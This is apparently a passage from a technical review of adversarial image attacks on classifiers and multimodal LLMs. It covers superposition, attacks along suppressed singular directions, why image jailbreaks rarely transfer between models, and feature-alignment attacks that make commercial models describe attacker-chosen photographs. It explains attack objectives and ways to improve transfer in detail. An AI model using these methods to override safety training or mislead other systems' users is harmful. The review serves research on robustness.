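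With ten classes and two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The same trend appeared in other architectures, and also without a narrow layer when strong regularisation (a training penalty on large weights) confined the hidden vectors to fewer dimensions.

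Geometry alone would produce part of this trend. To a first approximation, the push towards a class is the overlap between its direction and the shift in the hidden vector. In a plane, there are few ways to shift the vector from one class to another, so the shift has to point roughly along w_t − w_s. In ten dimensions there are more ways, and the other classes overlap so little with w_t − w_s that there is less to predict.

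The arrangement was also similar across training runs, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. This supports the prediction that an attacker needs a smaller change to reach a visually similar class than a dissimilar one. It also explains why a perturbation for one target can disturb classes that seem unrelated. On this account, whether a feature is non-robust depends on both the feature itself and which other features share its direction.

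The experiments give much less support to the idea that these overlaps cause most of a real classifier's vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, widening a vision transformer's last layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so attacks succeeded on a larger share of the images that the network had classified correctly. In the toy model, a similar change eliminated attacks.

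Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of reduced capacity, since resistance to blur and noise did improve along with ordinary accuracy. But removing most of the overlap between classes at the last layer didn't make the network robust. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that it is unresolved whether superposition is necessary for vulnerability in deep networks in general, and how often it is a cause.

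Pretraining can also remove the pattern that makes targets predictable. Stevinson and colleagues started from a vision transformer pretrained on about 14 million images, and the resulting model classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its ten class directions were about equally far apart, and their order varied from run to run, so knowing that cats resemble dogs would not help an attacker predict the easiest target. This matters for multimodal LLMs because their vision encoders are usually extensively pretrained too.

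### The gap between these tests and multimodal LLMs

None of these studies tests whether superposition causes attacks on a complete multimodal LLM to succeed. The theory applies most directly to CLIP used as a classifier, where the embeddings of the class names serve as the readout directions. It predicts that the best shift of an image embedding is in the direction from the source name's embedding to the target name's. How much the pixels have to change to produce this shift depends on the encoder as well as on the overlaps between the name embeddings.

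A targeted attack on a multimodal LLM often tries to make the model output a whole sentence, which may not correspond to any single direction. The relevant features could also lie in any of the model's layers. Researchers would have to identify these features before they could calculate how much their directions overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare clean and attacked images in a CLIP image encoder. Replacing the hidden vectors at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction restored the correct label for only 1% to 11% of attacked images, depending on the layer. The reconstruction therefore preserves most of what makes the attack work, so the autoencoder's features are reasonable candidates for explaining the attack. Stevinson and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and did not test whether overlaps between the features caused the errors.

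The closest work on vision-language models is *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which uses autoencoder features to recognise attacked images. Detecting attacks this way shows that they change the features, but they could do so whether or not they depended on superposition.

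## Directions that a model's layers amplify or suppress

How easily an attacker can change a representation also depends on how strongly each layer responds to the direction of the change. Most of the parameters of a multimodal LLM belong to matrices, and one matrix may enlarge a change along one direction and almost delete an equal change along another. Take

W = diag(10, 0.1)

which multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10 and the second by 0.1. A change of 0.01 along the first coordinate alters the output by 0.1. A whole unit vector along the second coordinate also produces an output of length only 0.1.

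The singular value decomposition finds such directions for any matrix. It writes W as UΣVᵀ, so that for an input z

W z = σ₁(v₁ · z)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · z)u₂ + …

The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular input directions of length 1, called right singular vectors or singular directions. The matrix turns each vᵢ into an output direction uᵢ multiplied by the singular value σᵢ. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, so the matrix amplifies the top directions most and suppresses the bottom directions most.

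An attacker could exploit the top directions by adding a small change along them, which the layer would amplify. To exploit the bottom directions, the attacker could turn the whole representation towards them, so that the layer passes on very little of it. In the example, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, 2) differ by 1 but their outputs differ by only 0.1, which makes the inputs hard to distinguish in later layers that receive only these outputs.

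### Amplifying a small change

The older account of vulnerability concerns amplification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described it with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every input x and every change δ. For a single matrix, L is the largest singular value. Common non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never enlarge a difference. The constant for a chain of layers is therefore at most the product of their largest singular values.

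Szegedy and colleagues calculated these values for AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight such layers. They ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving out the normalisation layers. Such a product is only an upper bound on amplification and can be far too high. For example, applying diag(10, 0.1) and then diag(0.1, 10) leaves every input unchanged, but the bound is 100. The bound is exact only if each layer's most amplified output lines up with the next layer's top direction. Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large bound therefore doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one guarantees that they don't.

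How small the bound L must be depends on the margin m, the difference between the two highest class scores. No change to the input shorter than m/(√2·L) can reverse their order. With a margin of 10 and a bound of 790,000, this length is about 0.000009, far less than one colour level in a single pixel value, so the guarantee is useless in practice. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) objects to judging a network by its Lipschitz constant alone, because rescaling the outputs changes the constant but not the network's vulnerability. For example, halving all the outputs halves both m and L, so the guarantee stays the same.

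Singular values also measure gain in Euclidean length, whereas most image attacks limit the largest change to any pixel value. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains that the corresponding gain of a matrix under this limit is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The same sum appears in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument.

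Attacks on image classifiers can succeed by using the directions that a layer amplifies most. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) computed singular vectors of the derivatives of hidden layers with respect to the image. With 64 images, it found single perturbations that each changed the predicted labels of more than 60% of 50,000 images. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) used no real images. It searched for a perturbation that, as it passed through the network, lined up with the direction each layer amplifies most. Using only half of the linear layers lowered the success rate by 4%.

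Their theory doesn't extend to multimodal LLMs. It assumes a chain of matrices and non-linear functions that never enlarge a difference, and a transformer isn't such a chain. Its attention layers multiply representations by one another, which can enlarge differences. Each block also adds its input to its output, so even a block whose matrices are all zero passes on its input in full, although the product of singular values is zero. (ResNet has the same additions, so Yan and Tian's bound doesn't strictly hold there either.)

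### Drifting towards the suppressed directions

In July 2026, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues investigated the bottom directions, drawing an analogy with reconstruction problems such as recovering a picture from incomplete measurements. Recovering the second coordinate from the output of diag(10, 0.1) means multiplying by 10, which also multiplies any error by 10. A language model doesn't reconstruct its earlier representations, so the analogy only suggests where information might get lost.

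For a set of N hidden vectors hᵢ, they measured alignment with k chosen singular directions as

Ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( vⱼ · hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖ )²

where i runs over the vectors and j over the k directions. Ψ is the average share of a vector's squared length that lies along those directions, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has a share of 0.36 along the top direction of diag(10, 0.1) and 0.64 along the bottom one.

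They first ran an existing untargeted attack, BSA, on 100 images. BSA makes the hidden representations as dissimilar as possible from those of the clean image. Its objective doesn't include singular directions, but alignment with the bottom ten directions still rose at the two matrices at the start of each MLP (the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately), while alignment with the top ten stayed the same or fell. There was no such trend in the attention layers. In a related test on Gemma 3, for which they plot results from two images, alignment with the bottom directions rose steadily as the attack progressed.

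The drift has several possible explanations, one of which is that the attack merely scrambles the representations. A random vector with 4,096 coordinates has, on average, 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of its squared length along any ten orthogonal directions. If ordinary representations have a smaller share than that along the bottom ten directions, scrambling them will raise it. Comparing the bottom ten with ten random directions would test this explanation.

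Ψ can also rise because the amplified part of a vector shrinks. Reducing (0.6, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.8) raises the bottom share from 64% to 98%, but the only change is along the top direction, where a small step has the greatest effect on the output. The drift is therefore also compatible with the amplification account. Both tests also used attacks that maximise dissimilarity between representations, so attacks on the output text may not cause the same drift.

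Small singular values can also interfere with the attacker's search. Backpropagation through a layer multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ, so a layer with W = diag(10, 0.1) turns a gradient of (1, 1) into (10, 0.1), which leaves little signal along the second direction. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) proposes an attack on autoencoders that counteracts this by adding the distortion after every intermediate layer to the objective. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues cite that work as evidence that restoring the gradient makes attacks stronger. A model with many suppressed directions may therefore look robust only because a standard search fails.

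### Pushing representations there on purpose

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then built SSGRA, an untargeted white-box attack. Like BSA, it tries to make the representations in the vision encoder and language model dissimilar to the clean ones, but its objective also includes increasing Ψ for the bottom directions of selected layers.

The experiments compared SSGRA with six other attacks on Gemma-3 4B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. In each setting, the model had to say what each of 100 ImageNet images showed. The perturbation budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these budgets equal about 0.5 to 1.3 colour levels, so rounding to whole levels when the image is saved might remove the smaller perturbations.

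The researchers scored how similar the model's description of the attacked image was to its description of the clean one. They used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, and ROUGE-L, which matches words in the same order. In the table, "extra damage" is how much lower the score was under SSGRA than under the strongest other attack, as a percentage of the score under that other attack. The middle columns give the share of non-attention layers with a very small singular value and the share with a large one.

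| Model | Smallest singular value below 0.001 | Largest singular value above 10 | Extra damage, BERTScore F1 | Extra damage, ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.9% | 18.8% | 7.90–19.74% | 30.5–95.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.7% | 19.4% | up to 7.46% | up to 18.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 12.2% | 11.3% | up to 0.80% | up to 3.07% |

(The paper gives 97.93% as the highest ROUGE-L figure for Qwen, but the scores at that budget, 0.232 and 0.028, imply 87.9%.)

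The improvement is large on Qwen, where tuning also removed BSA's aim from the objective, so the attack worked solely by pushing representations towards the bottom directions. Pushing them towards the top directions instead did only minor damage. These results are the study's best evidence that the bottom directions matter.

This result isn't evidence against the amplification account, because Yan and Tian align the *change* with the top directions, whereas this test aligned the whole representation. For example, the matrix diag(10, 0.1) maps the vector (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 0.08). Rotating the vector to the top direction, (1, 0), changes the output to (10, 0), which points almost the same way as the original output. Rotating it to the bottom direction, (0, 1), changes the output to (0, 0.1), which is nearly perpendicular to the original. One would therefore expect aligning the representation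 with the top directions to do less damage.

SSGRA brought hardly any improvement on Gemma. Another attack did better in BERTScore at the smallest and largest budgets, and in ROUGE-L at five of the seven budgets. At a budget of 0.002, an attack on the output text reduced ROUGE-L to 0.289, while SSGRA reduced it only to 0.407. The paper's statement that SSGRA was consistently the strongest attack on Gemma is therefore wrong.

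### Do more suppressed directions mean more damage?

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that models with a higher proportion of near-null directions, meaning directions with a singular value near zero, are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They write that Qwen has the highest proportion, which is consistent with its suffering most. But by their own counts, LLaVA has a larger share than Qwen at every threshold they report. Only Gemma's position fits the claim. Three models would be too few to establish a correlation even if all of them fitted, and these three also differ in size, encoder and training.

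The counts record how many layers have at least one very small singular value, so they don't measure the number of suppressed directions either. A layer with one such value counts the same as a layer with hundreds. The counts also leave out directions that a matrix deletes because its output is shorter than its input. A matrix that maps 1,000 numbers to 400 deletes at least 600 directions, even if all 400 of its singular values are large.

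The three models rank in the same order by their share of layers with a *large* singular value, so the table supports the amplification account just as well. The claim that near-null directions are more common than strongly amplified ones also depends on the threshold. If "small" means below 0.0001 instead of 0.001, fewer layers have a small singular value than have one above 10 in all three models.

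Extra damage is also a poor measure of vulnerability because it depends on how well the other attacks perform. Under SSGRA at the largest budget, Gemma's descriptions had a ROUGE-L score of 0.221 and LLaVA's had 0.236. By ROUGE-L, Gemma's descriptions changed slightly more, even though its share of layers with near-null directions is less than half of LLaVA's.

The researchers chose layers by trying the attack on each one separately, using a small validation set, and keeping those where it worked best. This is a reasonable way to build a strong attack, but it can't show that suppression made those layers vulnerable. The trials could test that much better than the comparison of three models does. Each model has more than 200 non-attention layers, so one could check whether the attack works better on layers that suppress more.

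Information that an MLP's matrices suppress can still reach later blocks, because each transformer block adds its input to its output. To show that the attack erases information, one would have to show that later layers no longer contain it, for example by testing whether a classifier trained on their outputs can recover the original object.

### Erasing one meaning and writing another

Under SSGRA, Qwen's response to a coastal scene became meaningless, LLaVA described an unrelated car crash instead of an ambulance, and Gemma described a flower as "Green Slime/Fizz Pop Rocks". The attacker chose none of these results. A targeted attack must both hide the original content and make the model produce the chosen text.

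Writing a chosen meaning is different because the input change it requires depends on the singular values. To change a layer's output by one unit along uᵢ, an attacker has to change its input by 1/σᵢ along vᵢ. With diag(10, 0.1), this takes a change of 0.1 along the top direction and 10 along the bottom one. The bottom directions are therefore good places to hide content, but writing through them requires the largest input changes. A layer that suppresses the directions needed for some target could protect against attacks aimed at that target.

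Targeted attacks use directions that influence the output or carry meaning. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) describes an attack that makes image classifiers rank several chosen classes first, in a chosen order. The attack builds each perturbation from right singular vectors of the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels. With 1,000 classes, this matrix has at most 1,000 non-zero singular values, so changing the image along any of the other singular vectors has, to a first approximation, no effect on the scores.

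*Attacking Gray-Box Large Vision-Language Models with Adaptive SVD-Structured Adversarial Alignment* (2026) also uses a singular value decomposition, but applies it to the target text's representation and moves image features into the resulting subspace. *VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, likewise keeps perturbations within a few directions that carry meaning. *V-Attack*, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that existing attacks can't precisely change one concept in an image, and attributes this to attention mixing information from the whole image into each visual token.

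Erasure might still help a targeted attack by removing the original content that competes with the new meaning. To test this, researchers would choose the target texts beforehand and count how often the model produces them. They would run the same targeted attack with no added push, with a push towards the bottom directions, and with a push towards the same number of random directions. All three runs would have the same budget and use layers chosen without reference to attack success. If only the bottom directions raised the success rate, suppression would matter for targeted attacks.

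Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that controlling near-null directions, in addition to the existing limits on large singular values, could make models more robust. However, raising small singular values could also make targeted attacks easier. Replacing diag(10, 0.1) with diag(10, 1) would preserve ten times as much of whatever lies along the second direction, and an attacker would need an input change only one tenth as large to produce a chosen output change along it.

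## Why some attacks carry over to other models and others do not

An attacker needs the target model's parameters to push its representations towards suppressed directions. Without them, the attacker can compute an attack on a surrogate model, but this only helps if the attack transfers to the target.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 models and found that images that overrode one model's safety training almost never worked on another. There had been good reason to expect transfer, because perturbed images often fool classifiers other than the one used to make them, and text that overrides one language model's safety training often works on others.

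One geometric explanation is that two models can give the same answers while storing information along different directions, so an attack fitted to one model's directions may have no effect on the other.

### Images that work on one model only

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for images that would do this for many harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, then rated how harmful and how helpful the replies were. Most of the attacked models came from Prismatic, a suite of vision-language models that combine different vision encoders, language models and training data. The researchers could therefore check whether attacks were more likely to carry over between models that shared a component.

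In an experiment that attacked 30 models one at a time, each image worked only on the model it was made for, even when another model had the same vision encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once didn't make the images carry over to other models. In each of three such groups, the image worked on all eight members but on no model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then attacked one model and tested the image on closely related versions, which had started from the same encoder, language model and random projector weights. The attacked model scored about 87.5% on the combined rating.

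| How the target differs from the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes over the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| A first training stage for the projector alone | – | no transfer |

Attacking eight closely related models together brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum. The exception was again the model whose projector was first trained alone, with the language model frozen. By the time the two were trained together, the projector no longer had its original random weights. Schaeffer and colleagues treat this as equivalent to starting from a different projector, and conclude that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

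The failure to find transferable image jailbreaks doesn't show that they are impossible, and a better search might find them. The result also concerns only one goal, a single image that makes a model comply with many requests. Attacks that make a model misdescribe an image have transferred more successfully, including to commercial models.

### The same function in different coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a talk at ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* workshop in April 2026, explains these findings by distinguishing two kinds of attack. A data-space attack changes the input, such as the words of a question. A representation-space attack changes the vectors inside the model, as Fort did when he directly set the vectors at a few input positions.

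Suppose two models compute the same two numbers, s and t, for every input, and both output s. Model A stores them as (s, t) and outputs the first coordinate, while model B stores them as (t, s) and outputs the second. Changing the input so that s rises by 1 raises both outputs by 1. But adding the vector (1, 0) to the hidden representation raises only A's output, because it changes t in B.

The general version replaces the swap with any invertible matrix Q. Let φ(x) be the hidden representation of input x in model A, with H coordinates, and let w be the vector that reads the output from it:

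f(x) = w · φ(x)

Model B has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout vector Qᵀw. Its output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x), so the two models agree on every possible input. Any change to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both. Adding a vector δ to the hidden representation changes the output of A by w · δ, but changes the output of B by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The attack transfers in full only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ.

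Among all vectors of a given Euclidean length, the one that raises the output of A most points in the direction of w. The share of its effect that survives in B is the transfer ratio

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

If Q is a rotation, R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is also random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, so R has mean 0 and variance 1/H. The average absolute value of R is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.08 in 100 dimensions and about 0.012 in 4,096 dimensions, a common vector length in language models. In 4,096 dimensions, an attack that raises A's output by 10 would typically move B's output by about 0.12, and in the wrong direction half the time.

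Large transfer ratios are extremely rare. For any t between 0 and 1, the probability that R exceeds t in size is at most

2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

With H = 4,096 and t = 0.1, this is less than 3 in a billion.

Many attacks target a hidden representation by changing the input, and these still count as data-space attacks. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues perturbed images so that their representations at several layers of a surrogate model resembled those of another class. They report the best targeted transfer between ImageNet classifiers at the time. This result doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the perturbed image passes through each classifier's own layers. The targeted attacks on embeddings in the earlier experiments, such as illusions and hubs, also work by changing the input.

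### Tests on classifiers and language models

The workshop paper tested the theory on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, ResNet18, using universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the attacked one, or slightly less well. Perturbations of any hidden layer tested worked on the attacked classifier but not on the others. The classifiers had the same layers and vector lengths, so a difference in architecture can't explain the failure.

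They also tested eight language models from several developers, with about 1 to 15 billion parameters, grouped so that models in the same group used vectors of equal length. They placed trainable vectors before harmful requests and adjusted them until the attacked model complied. These vectors almost always failed on the other models. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from classifiers because the search was unstable, and even on the attacked model, its success depended heavily on the random starting point.

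The same attack did transfer between versions of a single model. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several points during training, which gave 13 versions including the original. Many of the attacks worked as well on other versions as on the version they originally targeted.

To measure how similar two models' representations were, they gave both models the same 100 texts and averaged the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors:

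AvgCosine = (1/100) Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the vectors for text i at the same layer of the two models. The average was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models.

They also used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations. It compares the dot products between texts within one model to those within the other:

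CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL))

K contains the dot products aᵢ · aⱼ, and L contains bᵢ · bⱼ. Rotating all the vectors of one model leaves its dot products unchanged, so two models that differ only by a rotation have a CKA of 1. According to the theorem, an attack would still fail to transfer between them. A high average cosine should therefore predict transfer better than a high CKA.

The results fit this prediction. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions and also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models, where attacks usually failed. However, a CKA of 0.99 doesn't show that two models are rotated copies of each other, because the measure is unreliable with only 100 texts. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so two unrelated sets of them have almost the same pattern of dot products. For 100 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates,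 CKA is about 4,096/4,197, or 0.98. The average cosine doesn't have this problem, because it is close to zero for unrelated random vectors.

### Bypassing the projector

Text attacks can transfer between vision-language models. When text attacks computed on eight pairs of Prismatic models were tested on other models in the suite, without any image, every attack worked on some of those models. Resistance to transfer therefore seems to depend on images.

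To find out why, the researchers compared the representations of 100 small photographs in several models. Just after the projector, no two models represented the photographs similarly. In the last layer, the representations were highly similar across models built on the same language model. This suggested that different projectors map the same photograph to different representations, and that the language models then make these representations more similar.

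The researchers therefore left out the projector and added a perturbation directly to the visual tokens. They computed the perturbation using only the language model and found that it transferred to other models. The workshop paper concludes that aligning the representation spaces restores the transfer of image jailbreaks.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it bypassed the projectors without making them more alike, and an attacker who can only send an image can't bypass them. The perturbation also transferred even though the models' visual tokens for a photograph remained dissimilar. In the theorem, a single matrix Q determines both where a representation lies and how the rest of the model processes it. In a vision-language model these can vary separately, because the projector determines the position of the visual tokens and the language model determines the effect of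 changing them. Two models built on the same language model may therefore respond similarly to an added vector even if their projectors are completely different.

A more direct test would be to retrain one model's projector until its visual tokens match another model's, then check whether perturbed images transfer between the two models.

### An image is also an input

The workshop paper treats image attacks on vision-language models as representation-space attacks. It argues that words enter every model through a shared, discrete vocabulary, while images pass through a projector specific to each model, so the same image perturbation becomes perpendicular vectors in different models.

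The theorem doesn't imply this interpretation. If two vision-language models computed the same function from pixels to words, every perturbed image would transfer perfectly, however different their projectors were. Perpendicular changes to the visual tokens aren't enough to prevent transfer either, since each language model has learned to use the output of its own projector. Transfer fails only if the two models respond differently to the perturbed image, even though they respond similarly to ordinary ones.

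A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose two models share a vision encoder that outputs two numbers, z₁ and z₂. In ordinary images z₁ varies and z₂ is always zero. The models' scores for complying with a request are

Model A: z₁ + 5z₂

Model B: z₁ − 2z₂

The models agree on every ordinary image. Raising z₁ by 1 raises both models' scores by 1, while raising z₂ by 1 raises A's score by 5 but lowers B's by 2. An attacker who uses A as a surrogate will therefore mostly change z₂.

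The two models can have different coefficients for z₂ because training doesn't change them. In a linear model, gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so the coefficient of z₂ keeps its random starting value. Two models share it only if they started from the same weights.

This fits the exceptions Schaeffer and colleagues found. Attack images transferred partially between models with the same starting weights, less after longer training, and not at all when the projector had been trained in a separate first stage. It might also explain why a false description of an image's content transfers more easily than a jailbreak. Changing the apparent content moves the representation along directions in which ordinary images vary, and the models must represent images similarly along those directions. However, real projectors and language models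 aren't linear, and nobody has tested this account directly.

Shared origins also seem to matter for hubs, which transferred well only to ImageBind and the version of OpenCLIP it builds on. Each of these two encoders was among the surrogates for the other.

### Too many images to choose from

Schaeffer and colleagues offer a different explanation for why their image attacks did not transfer: the attacker has too much freedom. A well-known text attack that does transfer chooses about 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, which allows about 10¹⁰⁰ different texts. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, which allows about 10^2,000,000 different images.

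There are so many possible images that a search can find one that works on eight models without relying on anything they have in common with a ninth. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image for eight models took no longer to compute than an image for one, as one would expect if having to work on all eight hardly restricts the choice of image. If this explanation is right, limiting the search to fewer or simpler images might improve transfer more than adding models would.

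The later experiments are evidence that the attacker's freedom does not fully explain why some attacks fail to transfer. The attacker had even more freedom when choosing vectors directly, yet attacks of this kind transferred between fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, and between vision-language models when the researchers added the perturbation after the projector. Attacks on image classifiers also often transfer, even though the attacker can change very many pixel values.

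Whether an attack carries over may depend on both how freely it can search for an image and how much the models differ. If many images can successfully attack a model and most of them rely on details specific to that model, an unrestricted search will usually find one of those. Closely related models share more of these details, so the same search finds images that work on several of them.

### Similarity also matters for changes to the input

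Changes to the input do not always transfer to other models, so the distinction between data space and representation space is too simple if it implies that they do. In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe poor transfer as a common problem for ordinary adversarial examples and attribute it to differences in the models' feature spaces and in the boundaries they draw between classes.

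The usual tests on classifiers also make transfer easier. According to *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, researchers typically use surrogate and target networks that learned the same labels from the same data. Independently developed vision-language models may differ in their data, encoders and language models, so the choice of models could explain part of the contrast with classifiers.

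Stevinson and colleagues studied toy networks that had learned the same task. Changes to the input rarely transferred between two networks unless both had arranged their features similarly.

Similar representations also help text attacks transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 33 text attacks on 20 open models. An attack was more likely to transfer when the two models represented harmless requests similarly and when it was strong on the surrogate. Attacks in natural language also transferred more often than attacks in cipher.

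The researchers then trained a surrogate on its target's answers to harmless requests to make the two models more similar, and transfer increased. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training makes both the models' representations and their answers more alike, so the experiment can't show which change improved transfer. The researchers also warn that weak automatic judges greatly overestimate how often jailbreaks transfer, so some of the reported difference between text and images may come from how the replies were scored.

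A 2026 paper listed by MCML, a German research centre for machine learning, examines the refusal direction, which separates the requests that a language model refuses from those it answers. The transfer of text attacks correlated strongly with how much the original request activated this direction and how far the attack pushed the representation away from it. The size of the shift in perpendicular directions also mattered. Similarity in meaning between requests was only a weak predictor.

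These results support the part of the workshop paper's claim that says geometric similarity helps attacks transfer. They weaken another part by showing that text attacks, which the paper classes as data-space attacks, also depend on this similarity. The models evidently have to process the altered input in a similar way, as well as receive the same input.

### How far the theorem applies

Random rotations poorly describe the relationship between real models. Fine-tuned versions of one model are close to unrotated copies, so vectors transfer between them. Independently trained models may differ in what they represent as well as in the directions they use, in which case no rotation could turn one representation into the other. The researchers acknowledge this limitation of their theorem.

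The relationship between two models' representations need not be linear. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* reports that no linear map could align a model's representations of images with its representations of text. That result compares two modalities rather than two models, so it only shows that researchers can't assume a linear relationship between models.

The projector explanation applies best to models such as LLaVA, which have a separate encoder and projector. Rando and colleagues (2024) found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between versions of Chameleon, which processes image and text tokens in one network from the start. The workshop paper suggests that these versions may also represent images differently from one another, but its experiments covered only models with projectors.

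Some researchers expect the representations of different models to become more alike as models grow. This could make attacks transfer more easily, depending on the kind of similarity. If two models come to agree only on which inputs are close together, their representations could still differ by a rotation, and a vector taken from one would have no reliable effect in the other. For perturbed images, transfer also depends on whether the models come to agree on inputs unlike any in their training data.

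The workshop paper suggests that mismatched connections between components are a natural defence against transfer. An earlier version, from October 2025, also raised the possibility of randomly rearranging a model's weights to block such attacks. A rearrangement that preserves the model's function could stop an attacker who inserts vectors directly, for example in a system that accepts retrieved documents as vectors. By the theorem's reasoning, it would not stop an attack that uses a perturbed image, because the model would still compute the same words from the same pixels.

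## Targeted image attacks on commercial models through public encoders

Images that make one model describe the wrong picture often work on other models too, but images that override a model's safety training rarely do. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered photographs using only public models and showed them to five commercial ones. In 66.7% of attempts on average, the commercial model described a different photograph that the attacker had chosen.

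This is a feature-alignment attack. The attacker picks a source photograph x and a target photograph t, and searches for a small change δ that brings the altered source close to the target in several public encoders at once:

minimise Σₘ D( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fₘ is the m-th public encoder and D measures how far apart two representations are. An adversarial illusion misleads systems built on one known encoder. An attacker targeting a commercial model doesn't know its encoder, and hopes that an image change that works on several public encoders will also work on that one.

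The target is a photograph because earlier work found that attacks transfer better when they match an image to another image than to a text, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The modality gap may be the reason, since an altered photograph can probably reach the region of other photographs more easily than the region of texts.

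### Matching one vector or a set of vectors

Most earlier attacks represented each image as one global vector that summarises the whole picture. The distance D is then one minus the cosine similarity between the two images' vectors.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, refined this approach with an attack called MPCAttack. They took global vectors from three kinds of model: an encoder trained on captioned images, a multimodal LLM, and an encoder trained on images alone. They scaled each vector to length 1 and concatenated the three. The loss rewards similarity to the target's concatenated vector and penalises similarity to the source's. The cosine similarity of two concatenated vectors is the average of the three separate similarities, so the three models have equal weight, although Li and colleagues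 describe the balance between them as adaptive.

A global vector doesn't specify what each part of an image looks like. Models such as LLaVA take patch vectors as input instead, so matching the target's global vector doesn't guarantee visual tokens that represent the target.

FOA-Attack, the method from the 2025 paper, groups each image's patch vectors into a few clusters of similar vectors, averages each cluster, and matches the altered image's averages to the target's. Matching patches position by position would be too strict, because if the target shows a dog on the left, the altered image doesn't need a dog there to be described as "a dog". FOA-Attack matches the averages by optimal transport, which finds the pairing between the two sets with the smallest total difference.

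Suppose that the altered image has clusters A and B, and that the target's two clusters show a dog and grass. The cost of a pair is one minus its cosine similarity:

| | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cluster B | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each cluster has a mass of ½. A transport plan P sends an amount Pᵢⱼ from altered cluster i to target cluster j, and the best plan minimises the total cost Σ Pᵢⱼcᵢⱼ. Sending A to the dog and B to the grass has a total cost of ½(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.30, while the opposite pairing has a total cost of 0.45. If each altered cluster went to its nearest target, both would go to the dog at a total cost of 0.25, and nothing in the altered image would become more like grass. Transport rules this out because the grass must receive a mass of ½.

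The usual algorithm also adds an entropy term, which spreads some of the mass to pairs outside the best overall pairing. With a weight of 0.1, 82% of the mass in this example stays on the best pairing. The attack then changes the pixels to make each pair more similar, in proportion to its mass. It does this alongside the global match.

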